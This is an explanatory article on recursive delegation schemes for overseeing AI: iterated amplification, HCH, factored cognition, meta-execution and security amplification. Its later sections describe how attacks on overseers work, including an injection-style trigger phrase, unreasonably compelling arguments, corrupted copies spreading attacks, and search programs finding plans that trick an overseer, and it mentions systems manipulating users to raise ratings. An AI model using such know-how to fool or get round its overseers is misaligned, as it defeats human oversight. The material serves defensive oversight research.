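# Recursive task delegation for overseeing AI reasoning when no single process sees the whole

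## Why divide an overseer's work into small parts

Recursive task delegation is a family of procedures for answering questions that depend on more material than any one person or program can read. A top-level process, the controller, receives the question and returns the final answer, but reads only a small part of the material itself. It passes questions about the rest to executors, which are copies of the same agent or other processes that each work on one small part. Executors can pass on questions of their own, and all these questions and answers form a delegation tree. AI safety researchers study these procedures to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided, and to make the supervising system harder to manipulate than the people or models inside it.

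### Judging work that nobody has time to read

Suppose an AI system produces a two-thousand-page argument that a new chemical plant is safe to open, and an inspector has one working day to accept or reject it. Reading it once at two minutes a page would take about 67 hours. If the inspector skims the argument or relies on its summary, it will pass if it looks sound in the places where inspectors look. With delegation, the inspector checks only whether the main claims, if true, would show that the plant is safe, and gives each claim to an assistant. Each assistant checks in the same way whether the supporting claims would establish that claim, then passes them on to other assistants, until each question concerns a single calculation or measurement. Together they check every step, and each reads no more than a few pages.

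Scalable oversight covers methods that let supervisors with limited time and knowledge judge work of this kind. The problem comes up in training as well as in inspection, because a learning system needs a signal of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, are "beyond human scale", meaning that no single person can perform them or take in enough to judge how well someone else has. For these tasks, developers tend to use a measurable proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction. A system that optimizes such a proxy hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

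The same difficulty affects plans to have AI agents do safety research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that much of this research has no clear grading criteria and that people make systematic errors when judging it. Agents that learn from human approval will therefore tend to make the mistakes that people miss. The two leading remedies they name are training agents on easier tasks and trusting the skill to carry over, and scalable oversight, which can include breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. They doubt that existing schemes for breaking up judgements are good enough, because experts would still disagree on some subtasks and the schemes have no satisfactory way to combine answers whose errors are correlated. They still consider decomposition useful as long as each subtask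 is easier to judge than the whole, but how far that holds for safety research is an open question.

### Amplification and distillation

Iterated amplification, the scheme that Christiano and his co-authors proposed in 2018, turns delegation into a training method. It alternates two operations.

Amplification means building a more capable system out of many calls to a weaker one. In the 2018 version, a human expert is given a question and writes a subquestion, which a copy of the AI agent answers. The expert reads each reply before writing the next subquestion, and after a fixed number of rounds uses the replies to answer the original question. To compare two designs for a city's transit system, for example, the expert might ask which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost can be split further into construction, maintenance and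 disruption to the city. Weighing the replies takes value judgements as well as facts, and the hope is that the agent learns those judgements along with the skill.

An amplified system is slow because every answer takes many calls. Distillation trains a fast model to reproduce the slow system's answers. Here that model is the agent itself, which then serves as the assistant in the next round. At the start the agent answers at random, so the expert has to work alone, and the agent learns only the easy answers the expert can give without help. The expert can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for the agent, and the agent learns those harder answers too. Chi Nguyen (2020), in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, explains that amplification raises an agent's ability by some amount *a* and distillation lowers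 it by some amount *d*, so a round is worth running only if *a* is larger than *d*.

The gain per round can be small. Christiano and colleagues note that if ten copies working together do ten per cent better than one copy alone, the agent can still learn from them. A human organisation would need a larger gain to justify its payroll.

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) compares the procedure with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that used a neural network to guide a computationally intensive search through possible moves, trained the network to predict the moves the search chose, and repeated the cycle. The rules of Go determine who has won, but iterated amplification has no such external standard, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the expert divides questions and combines replies. Cotra therefore lists conditions that the scheme seems to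 need. Neither distillation nor amplification may introduce aims that the expert does not share, and at least some people must be able to solve ever harder problems as they receive more assistants, memory and time.

The 2018 experiments tested the training loop but not those conditions. Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems. One uses a permutation σ, which sends each of 64 items to a place in the same list, and the question is where an item *x* ends up after σ is applied a given number of times. For five applications, the decomposition is σ⁵(*x*) = σ(σ²(σ²(*x*))). The controller submits a question about where *x* goes after two steps, submits the same question about the result, and looks up the last step. It never has access to the whole rule. The agent learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the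 procedure that split the questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

In these experiments, a hand-written program rather than a person divided the problems. The results show that training can stay stable when the decomposition itself is the only standard. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not evidence that people can divide a messy real problem. The finished agent also answers directly, without keeping the delegation tree, and may reach its answer by a quite different route from the expert's.

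In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016), Paul Christiano describes a person who answers questions with the help of a machine. The machine perfectly imitates how that same person would answer with access to the same kind of machine, and so on without end. He calls this HCH, a recursive acronym for the title. Iterated amplification would approach HCH if amplification went on forever and distillation lost nothing. Nobody could build HCH, but it precisely defines the best that iterated amplification could achieve with a human expert. Christiano offers it as the best precisely specified model of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he also calls it pretty problematic.

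### Factored cognition

Whether HCH would work well depends on whether thinking can be divided into parts, which the non-profit organisation Ought treated as an empirical question. Its *Factored Cognition* starts from the questions a person can answer in fifteen minutes with a computer, which probably don't include technical questions about an unfamiliar branch of physics. Suppose that person has a hundred equally able assistants, who also have fifteen minutes each but run so fast that their answers come back at once, and that every assistant has a hundred assistants too. With three levels of assistants, the tree contains just over a million workers and about 29 years of continuous labour. No worker has more than fifteen minutes, so none of them learns the physics the way a student would.

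Factored cognition is Ought's term for reasoning that people or machines carry out as many small, mostly independent tasks. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans (2020) loosely state the hypothesis behind it, that complex cognitive tasks can be solved by "recursive decomposition into self-contained, interpretable sub-tasks". A subtask is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing what it is for. For example, someone helping with a hard physics problem need not know that the problem concerns physics. In their experiment, each participant had ten minutes, which may be just enough time to read the instructions for a complex task.

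This condition is much stricter than ordinary division of labour. Christiano and colleagues cite human organisations, which often outperform individuals, as a reason to expect decomposition to work. But the members of a research team usually know what problem the team is solving, and they use that knowledge constantly. The success of organisations therefore only weakly supports Ought's version of the hypothesis.

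The pieces are kept short and isolated partly because a machine can learn to imitate brief, explicit steps more easily than a long stretch of private thought. Andreas Stuhlmüller adds, in a 2018 talk on the project for Ought, that if each worker sees only one question and the answers to its subquestions, no hidden state can build up across the system. Any bad outcome would then have to result from a series of steps that people had endorsed one by one. Stuhlmüller says this is far from a guarantee, but a better starting point than a system that learns only from whether its results look good.

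### Random failures and attacks

The arguments so far have been about capacity, and how many small workers may manage a task that one cannot. The argument from manipulation starts with a weakness that adding workers does not fix.

Suppose an overseer fails at random on one question in a hundred, perhaps because of tiredness. If ten copies of that overseer answer each question, the majority answer can be used instead. When the failures are independent, the chance that five or more copies fail on the same question is about one in forty million. Combining agents in this way to make rare random failures rarer is called reliability amplification.

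An attack is an input that makes an agent consistently stop behaving helpfully and honestly. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, suggests that an attack on a human overseer might be a misleading philosophical argument, blackmail, or an adversarial example, meaning an input that exploits a quirk in how the overseer processes what it sees. Suppose a document contains an argument that would persuade the overseer to sabotage the task. Ten copies of the overseer who read it have the same weaknesses, so the argument corrupts all ten and their vote is unanimous but wrong. The arithmetic of the previous paragraph no longer applies, because it relied on the copies failing independently.

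A delegation tree can increase the risk of corruption. Saunders points out that a corrupted copy can try to spread the attack to others, for instance by writing it into an answer that another copy will read. Adding copies makes the system more capable but, unless something else changes, also gives an attack more places to start. If every worker in Ought's three-level tree had an independent one-in-a-million chance of coming across a corrupting idea, the chance that at least one would do so is about 64 per cent.

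Each copy has to read less. If no copy sees enough of the document to take in the corrupting argument, the argument can't corrupt any of them, and an attacker has to find an input that still does harm after the system has divided it into pieces. Security amplification is the attempt to combine agents in this way into a system for which harmful inputs are much harder to find than they are for any single agent in it.

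### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

In April 2018 Saunders noticed that discussions of Christiano's approach conflated two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, can read as much of the input as that time allows, and can look at whatever a subtask returns. The chemical plant inspector is one, as are Ought's fifteen-minute workers if they may read and write long messages. A low-bandwidth overseer may see only inputs from a small fixed set, and this limit applies to replies to its own subquestions as well as to the original question. It must pass along anything larger unread, which Christiano's meta-execution scheme allows.

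As Saunders reconstructs the argument, Christiano proposed the narrower overseer for security. An overseer who can read any input might read an attack, and over enough rounds of amplification, some copy probably will. If the overseer can receive only a small, fixed set of inputs, developers can look for attacks in advance and strengthen the overseer against those they find. In principle, they could record the overseer's response to every permitted input and replace the person with a lookup table. Saunders suggests using this comparison to check one's own optimism, since anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

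That is a demanding test, and the exercise left Saunders more nervous about the approach. A low-bandwidth overseer can use very little of the common sense and half-conscious skill that a high-bandwidth overseer brings to each piece of work. People would therefore first have to work out explicitly how to reason in tiny steps, and the AI would then learn from that. Saunders still saw value in experiments with high-bandwidth oversight, some version of which researchers could already build in 2018. If people cannot divide a problem when each of them may read freely for fifteen minutes, they will not manage it when each sees only a few words. Success is weaker evidence, because it carries over to the low-bandwidth case only if the fifteen-minute pieces can also be divided.

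## How meta-execution handles an input nobody reads whole

A low-bandwidth overseer has to work on documents it is not allowed to read. Ordinary delegation doesn't make this possible, because whoever passes on a question must also pass on the material it concerns. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of sorting a list of a million items. A person with fifteen minutes might divide that job among assistants, but would first have to receive the list. In meta-execution, Paul Christiano's scheme, executors instead pass on labels that stand for the material.

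### Messages, pointers and four operations

Meta-execution builds everything from messages, which consist of text and pointers. A pointer is a label, such as [red], that stands for another message or an executor. An executor who receives "Is [red] longer than [blue]?" sees the question and the two labels, but not what they stand for. The message that [red] stands for can contain further pointers, so a tree of short messages can represent an object of any size. A book, for instance, can be a chain in which each message contains one sentence and a pointer to the rest.

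At the start an executor, whom Christiano calls a meta-executor, sees only the message at the root of the tree. It then has four operations:

- It can look at another part of the tree by following a pointer. The text of that message becomes visible, along with any pointers in it.
- It can create a new executor, who has not seen anything yet, and receive a pointer to it.
- It can send a message to an executor and see the reply.
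- It can reply, which ends its own work. The reply goes to whoever sent the question.

An executor writes messages by combining its own words with pointers it already holds. If [green] stands for one item and [purple] for a list, the executor can ask for the smallest element of "the list with first element [green] and remaining elements [purple]". This lets it build a new list and ask about it without knowing what either part contains. It can also add "according to [blue]", where [blue] is an executor that can compare two elements. The recipient can then find the smallest element without knowing whether the list contains numbers or job applications.

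People can try a version of this in Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line program for breaking questions into subquestions. Its four actions are slightly different: ask a subquestion, rewrite a scratchpad, unlock a pointer, and reply. Answers to subquestions arrive locked. A person can put a locked answer into the next question without unlocking it, even before anyone has worked the answer out.

### From a question to an action

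Christiano designed meta-execution to build an agent that acts on its inputs. When the system receives an input, a program puts a standard question at the root of the tree: "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" [red] is the system's memory of earlier inputs, and [blue] is the new input, which may be a one-line request or a two-thousand-page safety argument. The controller sees the same words either way, and its reply determines both what the system outputs and what it stores for next time.

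In Ought's account of plain recursive question-answering, an executor reads its question and decides what to do next. Meta-execution adds a layer by handing that decision to a separate tree of executors, who start from the standard question "What action should we take?" and examine the task piece by piece through pointers. People or models still make every choice at the bottom of the tree, but they choose how to examine the task, and none of them has to take in the whole task. *What does meta execution without indirection look like*, a query on the forum LessWrong, includes a guess that fits this account, which is that without the extra layer the tree would begin with the specific question to be answered.

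Ought sees two benefits in reading an input in pieces. It may protect against harmful inputs, and it lets the system store and reuse actions, because an action an executor chose without looking at some content will still work when that content is different.

The controller's reply is a message that may be full of pointers, so a program cannot simply print it. The program parses it by sending executors simpler and simpler questions, starting with "What string should the agent output?" It then asks for the first character of the message that comes back, then for the string without that character, and so on to the end. It asks for each character's ASCII code, the number that represents that character in a computer, and then whether that number is zero and whether it is even.

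If the output is the digit 7, for example, its ASCII code is 55. The program can recover 55 by asking whether the number is even, asking for half of it, rounded down, and repeating with the result until it reaches 0. The halves are 27, 13, 6, 3, 1 and 0, and the answers about evenness (odd, odd, odd, even, odd, odd) give the binary digits of 55 from right to left. An executor must answer the evenness questions with "yes" or "no", and the program asks again if it replies with anything else. All interpretation of language therefore happens inside the tree, and the program outside needs to recognise only two words.

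The program asks separately what state the agent should end up in. A state is already a message, so the program stores the reply without parsing it and keeps its pointers intact.

### Why executors never change anything

Executors can't alter messages. An executor that asks for a sorted version of [purple] gets a pointer to a new list, say [black], and [purple] stays in its original order. If a list is stored as a tree of messages, a new version can share parts with the old one. A list of eight numbers might take fifteen messages: one for each number, one for each pair, one for each half and one for the whole. Replacing one number then takes four new messages, and the new list reuses the other eleven.

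Executors don't change either. Christiano assumes that the agent is digital, so the system can copy it at any moment. Whoever sends executor A a question receives the reply and a pointer to A′, a copy that remembers the exchange. The original A stays available, with no memory of it. In Ought's illustration, the first question is about the size of an American football field and the follow-up is "What about a soccer field?" Only A′ can answer the follow-up, because A doesn't know that the sender is asking about size. The sender can also put two different follow-ups to A′ without either one affecting the other. In HCH, by contrast, every question goes to an assistant with no memory of earlier ones.

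Memory of this kind makes it harder to keep each view small. A copy that has answered a hundred follow-ups has read a hundred short messages, which together may amount to a document that no executor was supposed to read whole. An executor who sends every question to the latest copy of one assistant is no longer really dividing the work. The four operations allow this, so preventing it requires either a separate limit or restraint by the executors.

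Nobody can save a person's state of mind and return to it later, so Ought treats the written record as the memory. A different person can answer each follow-up after reading the questions and replies so far, but anything the previous person thought and did not write down is lost. *Patchwork* also assumes that a person who sees the same screen will always take the same action, so once someone has acted on a given screen, the program can repeat the action without asking again.

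A purely functional system computes new values and never overwrites old ones. Christiano makes meta-execution purely functional to limit how much an executor has to know. If an executor could sort a list in place, for example, it would need to know whether any others holding pointers to that list relied on the original order. Conventional programs handle this with rules about who may change what, and the rules differ from program to program. If meta-execution allowed such changes, developers would have to build rules into the agent from the start that suited every task the system ever meets.

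If nobody can change shared memory, an executor affects the others only through its reply, so it only needs to know what an accurate and helpful reply would be. Ought reduces the instruction to one line: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." Christiano knew of no other model of computation with a comparably simple rule, and thought most departures from this one would make the scheme much uglier.

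Under the rule, executors don't need to know how the rest of the system uses its memory, but they still have to judge what would help. For example, the size of a football field could be given as a length or an area, and the better answer depends on what the figure is for. Ought suggests giving the executor a pointer to the surrounding computation so it can ask which unit would be most useful there. Asking adds another question to the tree and uses up more of the available work.

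### Budgets

Since executors can create executors, a tree could grow forever. Christiano prevents this with a budget, which in his example gives the first executor 10⁹ operations. Each look and each message uses one operation. An executor that sends a message and expects a reply must also hand over part of its remaining budget, and the recipient returns whatever it does not use. An executor with nothing left has to reply immediately, though it can use the reply to explain where it got stuck and ask for more. Every operation comes out of the first executor's budget, so the whole tree can never perform more than 10⁹ operations.

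*Patchwork* has no budgets, and Ought had to write a separate check to stop its automated steps from looping endlessly. Adding budgets would make it harder to reuse actions, because an executor's budget is part of what it sees. If two executors face the same question with 4,812 and 4,811 operations left, the program treats their situations as different and cannot reuse one's action for the other. According to Ought, Christiano addressed this in some implementations by showing budgets only to the nearest power of ten. Another option is to put the budget behind a pointer, so that an executor asks about it only when the amount matters.

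*Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for language models that has similar parts. A model can call further copies of itself, pass them its data and history by reference, and work under a spending limit that all the copies share.

### The smallest of eight numbers

In this example, the controller receives the question "What is the smallest number in [list]?" and a budget of 40 operations, where [list] stands for 31, 12, 45, 7, 28, 19, 53, 16. To keep the example short, the tree starts with this question and leaves out the layer about what an agent should do. The labels here are descriptive to make the example easy to follow, but an executor would see arbitrary ones.

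The controller looks at [list], which leaves it 39 operations. It sees the text "eight numbers: [first four] followed by [last four]". It creates an executor, which uses no operations because Christiano's rule counts only looks and messages, and asks it for the smallest number in [first four]. The message uses one operation and the controller gives the executor 16 more, so it has 22 left. The executor replies "The smallest is [x]" and returns two unused operations, which brings the controller back to 24. The controller does the same for [last four], receives [y], and has nine left. It then asks a third executor which of [x] and [y] is smaller, using one operation for the message and giving the executor two. The answer is "The smaller is [z]", so the controller replies to the original question with "The smallest is [z]". It has six operations left and has not seen any of the numbers in the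 list.

The executor responsible for the first four numbers does the same on a smaller scale. It sees its list as "four numbers: [first pair] followed by [second pair]" and asks about each pair, giving each question four operations. It then uses part of its remaining budget to compare the two results and returns the two operations it has left.

An executor responsible for a pair looks once, sees "two numbers: [a] and [b]", and sends both pointers to a comparer. Only the comparer looks at the numbers. The comparer for the first pair sees 31 and 12 and replies with a pointer to 12.

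| Executor | What it sees, besides its question and the replies | What it holds only as pointers | Looks | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | "eight numbers" and two labels | both halves of the list, both candidates, the answer | 1 | 3 |
| Executor for the first four | "four numbers" and two labels | both pairs, both candidates, the answer | 1 | 3 |
| Executor for the last four | "four numbers" and two labels | both pairs, both candidates, the answer | 1 | 3 |
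| Four executors for pairs | "two numbers" and two labels each | both numbers, the answer | 4 | 4 |
| Seven comparers | 31 and 12; 45 and 7; 28 and 19; 53 and 16; 12 and 7; 19 and 16; 7 and 16 | nothing | 14 | 0 |
| Total | | | 21 | 13 |

The 14 executors perform 34 operations in total. For a list of *n* numbers, where *n* is a power of two, the same method takes 5*n* − 6 operations. This is more work than reading the list once, but no executor performs more than four operations, however long the list is. With 2²⁰ numbers, just over a million, the total is about 5.2 million operations. Christiano's example budget of 10⁹ would be enough for a list of 134 million numbers.

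A budget that is too small causes a visible failure. If an executor for a pair had only three operations, it would use two to look and send its message, leaving one for the comparer. The comparer would look at 31, run out, and reply that it could not look at the other number. The executor would have no operations left either, so it could only report the problem to its own parent, which might try again with a larger budget.

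A wrong answer is harder to notice. If the comparer that sees 45 and 7 mistakenly picks 45, the first half of the list yields 12, and so does the whole tree. Nobody above that comparer has seen the 7, so nobody has reason to question the result. Ought notes that one bad reply anywhere in a recursive scheme can spoil the final answer unless its users are careful. Here, that would mean using more comparers and checking that they agree.

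The narrow view also makes the work easier to automate. The four executors for pairs see the same text and have the same budget, and the same is true of the two executors for the halves. If a person played all 14 roles in a system that stores actions, they would have to think about only ten of them: the controller, one half, one pair and the seven comparisons. With a million numbers, there are about a million executors that handle lists, but the person would have to act for only 20 of them, as long as those on each level receive equal budgets. Storing actions doesn't reduce the person's work on comparisons, because the comparers look at actual numbers. Ought's own example is counting the items in a list, which takes two stored patterns whatever the list's length. An executor who finds the list empty replies with zero, and any other executor asks for the length of the remainder and adds one.

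According to Ought, recursion and pointers are enough to run any computation, because each executor can carry out one step of a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time and can follow any algorithm. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves a related result for models that call themselves. Together, the calls can solve problems whose running time is exponential in the size of each call's limited working space. Both results concern tasks whose steps somebody can write down, such as finding the smallest number, but nobody has a complete set of steps for understanding a sentence.

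### An eight-word sentence

The sentence "The inspector read the report on the train" can be represented as a tree in much the same way as the list. In Ought's version, the top message describes text that starts with one word and continues with the others, with a pointer to each part. Each word is in turn represented as a first letter followed by more letters. An executor can follow these pointers to any single word without seeing the rest of the sentence.

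Finding the meaning of a phrase is less straightforward than finding a minimum, because it isn't obvious where to split the phrase. Christiano suggests trying every split. An executor interpreting an eight-word phrase can split it in seven places. For each split, it asks a second executor for the plausible meanings of the left part and a third for those of the right part, with an estimate of how plausible each meaning is. It then asks, for every pair of meanings, what they could mean together and how plausible the combination is.

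This sentence has at least two readings. If it is split after "read", "the report on the train" stays together and could mean a report about the train. If it is split after "report", "on the train" can describe where the inspector was while reading. The top executor receives both readings as pointers, with an estimate of how plausible each one is. Each reading is itself a tree of messages, perhaps starting with "an event in which [someone] read [something]", so the executors who combine meanings can also work without seeing everything. They can judge plausibility by asking what each reading would imply, or how often people use similar phrases in a large collection of text.

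If executors try every split and each starts from scratch, a phrase of *n* words leads to 3ⁿ⁻¹ questions about the meaning of some phrase. That is 2,187 questions for this eight-word sentence and about 1.2 billion for one of twenty words, which exceeds Christiano's example budget before anyone has compared two meanings. But most of those questions are repeats. An eight-word sentence contains only 36 unbroken stretches of words, and a twenty-word sentence contains 210. Because messages never change, every executor who asks about a given stretch can use the same answer, provided that fresh executors treat the same question the same way.

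The executors at the bottom still have to use judgement. For example, one of them has to estimate how plausible it is that "the report on the train" means a report about a train. The previous paragraph may say that the inspector was travelling to work, but the executor can find that out only if it has a pointer to that paragraph and asks about it.

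## What it means to make a system harder to attack

Meta-execution lets executors work on material that none of them could read in full. In October 2016, Paul Christiano proposed it as a plausible way to achieve security amplification too, but he did not claim to have shown that it works.

### Multiplying the work of finding an attack

Christiano starts from a policy, which is any procedure that chooses an output for each input. A policy is more secure the harder it is to find an input on which it behaves badly. He loosely defines "behaves badly" as failing to do even roughly what people want. The amplified policy has to be significantly more secure than the original, but it may be far slower, taking a day where the original takes a second.

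Christiano preferred to measure how hard bad inputs are to find rather than how rare they are, because a rare input can be easy to find. Suppose a policy fails whenever a document contains the words "ignore the question above". Hardly any randomly chosen documents contain them, but an attacker might well try them first. If the trigger is instead a random forty-character password, an attacker who doesn't know it has almost no chance of guessing it.

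The attacker may be a search program rather than a person. Suppose a program samples a billion plans at random and keeps the one that an overseer rates highest. If one plan in a hundred million would trick the overseer into giving a top rating, the sample will contain about ten such plans, and the program may well keep one of them. If such plans were 1,024 times harder to find, the chance that the sample contained any would be only about one per cent. A main reason for Christiano's interest in the problem was that he wanted to use weak but trustworthy agents to judge the results of large searches.

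Each round of security amplification has to multiply the difficulty of an attack. In the invented figures below, an attacker needs one day to find a harmful input before the first round.

| Rounds | Each round doubles the difficulty | Each round adds one day | Each round doubles the difficulty, but another kind of attack always takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| 5 | 32 days | 6 days | 30 days |
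| 10 | 1,024 days | 11 days | 30 days |
| 20 | about 2,870 years | 21 days | 30 days |

The last column shows what Christiano calls an obstruction, a type of vulnerability that a round of amplification does not make much harder to exploit. Attackers can choose their method, so a single obstruction limits the security of the whole system. Christiano accepts that difficulty is not one number, and asks only that some notion of it rise significantly. To be useful, that notion has to cover the methods attackers would use.

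The starting policy must also be fairly secure. If an executor mishandled one in a hundred ordinary messages, a tree of a thousand messages would almost certainly contain a failure even if nobody was attacking it. Christiano thinks people meet this condition, because we can set up a human overseer whom other people cannot reliably exploit. The overseer doesn't have to withstand a much more intelligent attacker, since later rounds are supposed to provide that protection.

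A more familiar approach is to search for weaknesses and fix them. In an exchange with Christiano, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long questioned his proposals, said he knew of two ways to secure a computer system: prove that it is secure, or find its vulnerabilities before an adversary does. Dai doubted that anyone could find them all first if the adversary was even slightly smarter. Security amplification would avoid this problem by removing vulnerabilities without identifying them. Christiano therefore doesn't count it as security amplification when an amplified agent becomes clever enough to discover its own weakness, because a weak agent would take too long to become that clever.

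### How executors get in an attacker's way

Some executors look directly at small pieces of the input, so an attacker can choose what they see. Others see messages written by executors. The input still influences those messages, but so do the executors who process it, and Christiano assumes that these executors try not to create anything that they or their copies would handle badly. An attacker has to overcome those efforts to get a dangerous message to an executor higher in the tree.

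Suppose page 900 of the chemical plant's safety argument contains a paragraph that would persuade anyone who read all of it to approve the plant immediately. Each executor at the bottom of the tree reads only a word or two and answers questions about them. An executor higher up might receive the question "Does [p] give a reason to believe [q]?", where [p] stands for the paragraph and [q] for a claim about pressure valves. The attacker wrote the paragraph but not that question. To make the question harmful, the attacker would have to predict how several executors would describe the paragraph.

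In his *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah described the attacker's task as getting an attack "through" the abstract reasoning. He also explained that randomness could help, because an executor can write many versions of a subquestion and send one at random, so an attack that depends on one wording will usually fail. If one wording in ten is dangerous, the attack succeeds a tenth of the time. If eleven copies choose their wordings independently and the system takes the majority answer, the chance that six or more choose a dangerous one is about one in 3,400. Here security amplification supplies the randomness, and reliability amplification uses it to make failure rare.

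Random wording is harder to combine with the computational shortcuts that make meta-execution practical. If a program reuses stored actions, an attacker who learns a stored wording can tailor an attack to it. When many executors share one answer, their failures are also no longer independent.

None of this filtering protects the executors who look at the raw input. They are safe only if the pieces they see are too small to harm them.

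### A phrase that breaks the agent

Christiano considered three kinds of vulnerability to see whether the mechanism could work. In the simplest, an agent fails badly whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". In a harder version, thinking of the phrase is enough to make the agent fail. If someone reveals the letters one at a time, it may guess the ending at "not playing so" and fail before it has read the rest.

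Executors could use pointers to handle a sentence containing the phrase, as with the sentence about the inspector. In one message, some person "does not satisfy the property [z]", and [z] would point to "is currently performing action [w]". The system could then use the sentence even though none of its members had read or imagined it.

The executors don't know which phrase is dangerous, so they can't avoid it. An attacker might submit a long story about a card club whose plot depends on which member was not playing solitaire at nine o'clock. An executor who summarises the story could easily produce the dangerous phrase. Christiano's answer is to vary the wording, so that one executor might ask who was "doing something else" and another might ask who had "put the cards away". The attacker then has to construct a situation in which most summaries use the same three words.

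This is a good reason for hope when an unusual wording triggers the failure. Writing such a story is clearly more work than typing the phrase, though nobody knows whether it is twice as much work or a thousand times as much. The defence is weaker if the agent fails on the idea itself, because every summary that preserves the meaning may trigger the failure. Christiano also concedes that the defence doesn't cover common phrases, since an agent that fails on "one more" does not meet the requirement that the starting policy be fairly secure.

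Taking every sentence apart would be very slow, but Christiano does not expect it all to happen in one round. In one round, executors can divide a thousand-word message into sentences and read each sentence whole. In another, executors can handle sentences more safely by dividing them into words. Executors can take more care as the tasks get smaller.

### An argument that persuades without being right

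The next vulnerability is to unreasonably compelling arguments, which convince people without giving them good reason to be convinced. Reading other people's arguments may usually make an overseer's beliefs more accurate, but an argument from a much more intelligent source might persuade the overseer of almost anything. Rewording the argument would not help if the problem is in the reasoning.

Executors would have to judge the argument without reading all of it. They might ask whether "conclusion [x]" follows from "premises [a] and [b]" and open the pointers only as far as necessary. Christiano believes that people can find procedures at least slightly more abstract than reading an argument and consulting their intuition, and would consider them more accurate.

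A report might argue that every valve in a plant passed inspection, and therefore that no valve will leak. A reader who has just read forty pages about how careful the inspectors were may accept this. An executor who sees only "every [v] passed [t], therefore no [v] will [l]" is more likely to notice that the argument gives no reason to think that whatever passes [t] will not [l].

Abstraction can also hide mistakes. Suppose "safe" means "compliant with the regulations" in the report's claim that the plant is safe, but "free of hazards" in its claim that safe plants do not injure people. If executors represent both uses with the same pointer, the argument becomes "[plant] is [s], nothing that is [s] injures people, therefore [plant] will not injure people", which is valid. Only an executor who compares the two uses in context can catch the error. Christiano's hope is therefore more convincing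 for missing steps than for words that change their meaning.

He offers a test for whether someone has evaluated an argument properly. The evaluation was wrong if, after fully understanding which steps you would take and why, you would not think you ought to have been persuaded. For example, learning that a speaker's pleasant voice will change your mind gives you no reason to change it now. A system could apply this test by showing an executor an abstract record of the evaluation and asking whether the record justifies the conclusion.

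If a bad argument passes this review, Christiano sees two possible explanations. One of the steps may have been persuasive for bad reasons, in which case another round could break that step down further. Or the reviewer may have misjudged the sequence of steps as a whole. Another executor could then review the review, but the argument might be just as persuasive at that level and every level above it.

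An argument of that kind would be a fixed point, meaning that further review would leave the verdict unchanged. It would also be an obstruction, because however many rounds of amplification developers carried out, finding an attack could never be harder than finding that argument. If the argument took thirty days to find, no number of the table's doublings could make the system take longer than thirty days to break.

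Christiano could not think of a plausible example of an argument that passed every review but was plainly wrong. He suggested that passing every review might mean the argument was convincing for reasons the overseer endorses. But the reviewers are copies of one agent, so they may all accept the same mistaken rule. Suppose a book tells its readers to trust its advice on how to reason, and an agent does so. When a copy reviews that decision, it consults the book and concludes that the decision was sensible, and so does every later copy. A careful overseer would reject this book, but the example shows that endorsement at every level does not guarantee that a conclusion is true.

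Christiano thought the much more likely failure was that executors would be unable to evaluate arguments in this abstract way. The system would then have to let someone read the argument directly, and meta-execution would provide no protection against it.

### An intuition that nobody can break down

Christiano imagines a question that a person can answer within twenty seconds without being able to explain the answer, which leaves no steps to inspect. Most such answers may be sound, but a few could be badly wrong. In his example, a person panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture and answers irrationally. An attacker could write an input that makes the whole decision depend on such a question.

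Executors cannot look inside the intuition, but they can change how the tree uses it:

- They can ask many random variants of the question, to find out whether the answer depends on irrelevant details.
- They can examine the question abstractly for signs that intuition may be unreliable here.
- They can treat the reaction as one piece of evidence, so that a strong feeling does not settle the matter alone.
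- They can compare reactions to a range of similar cases and draw a conclusion from the whole pattern.

Asking variants of a question works best when an error depends on how the question is worded. An executor might approve a policy that saves 200 of 600 people but reject one under which 400 of the 600 die, although the outcomes are the same. Asking both questions exposes the inconsistency but doesn't show which answer is better. If the executor gives the same wrong answer to every variant, adding variants only increases the system's confidence in that answer.

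Christiano replies that if an intuition survives all these checks, it is no longer clear why anyone should call it a vulnerability. This argument is more persuasive for questions of value than for questions of fact. If every variant of a question leads an engineer to trust a bridge and the bridge collapses, the intuition was wrong, however consistent it was. Executors can sometimes guard against this by looking up what happened to similar bridges. For a moral question there may be nothing comparable to look up, so the dispute becomes about what a correct answer would be.

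Christiano proposed testing these ideas with people, who can act as executors without any advanced AI. One test would compare abstract judgements of arguments with direct ones. Another would choose a simple idea and check whether people could make decisions without any of them encountering it, even when someone designed the inputs to expose them to it. He had spent part of the previous summer trying out meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer, and became significantly more optimistic about claims of this kind. That is weak evidence about security, and Christiano expected it would be hard to tell whether meta-execution improved security even if it worked. He later concluded that meta-execution cannot work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

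### What repeated training leaves in place

Security amplification is too slow to repeat without distillation. If one round makes a second of work take a day, a second round would make it take more than 230 years. Developers would therefore distil each amplified system before starting the next round. The aim is to remove a person's weaknesses round by round, and the agents need not become more capable in the process.

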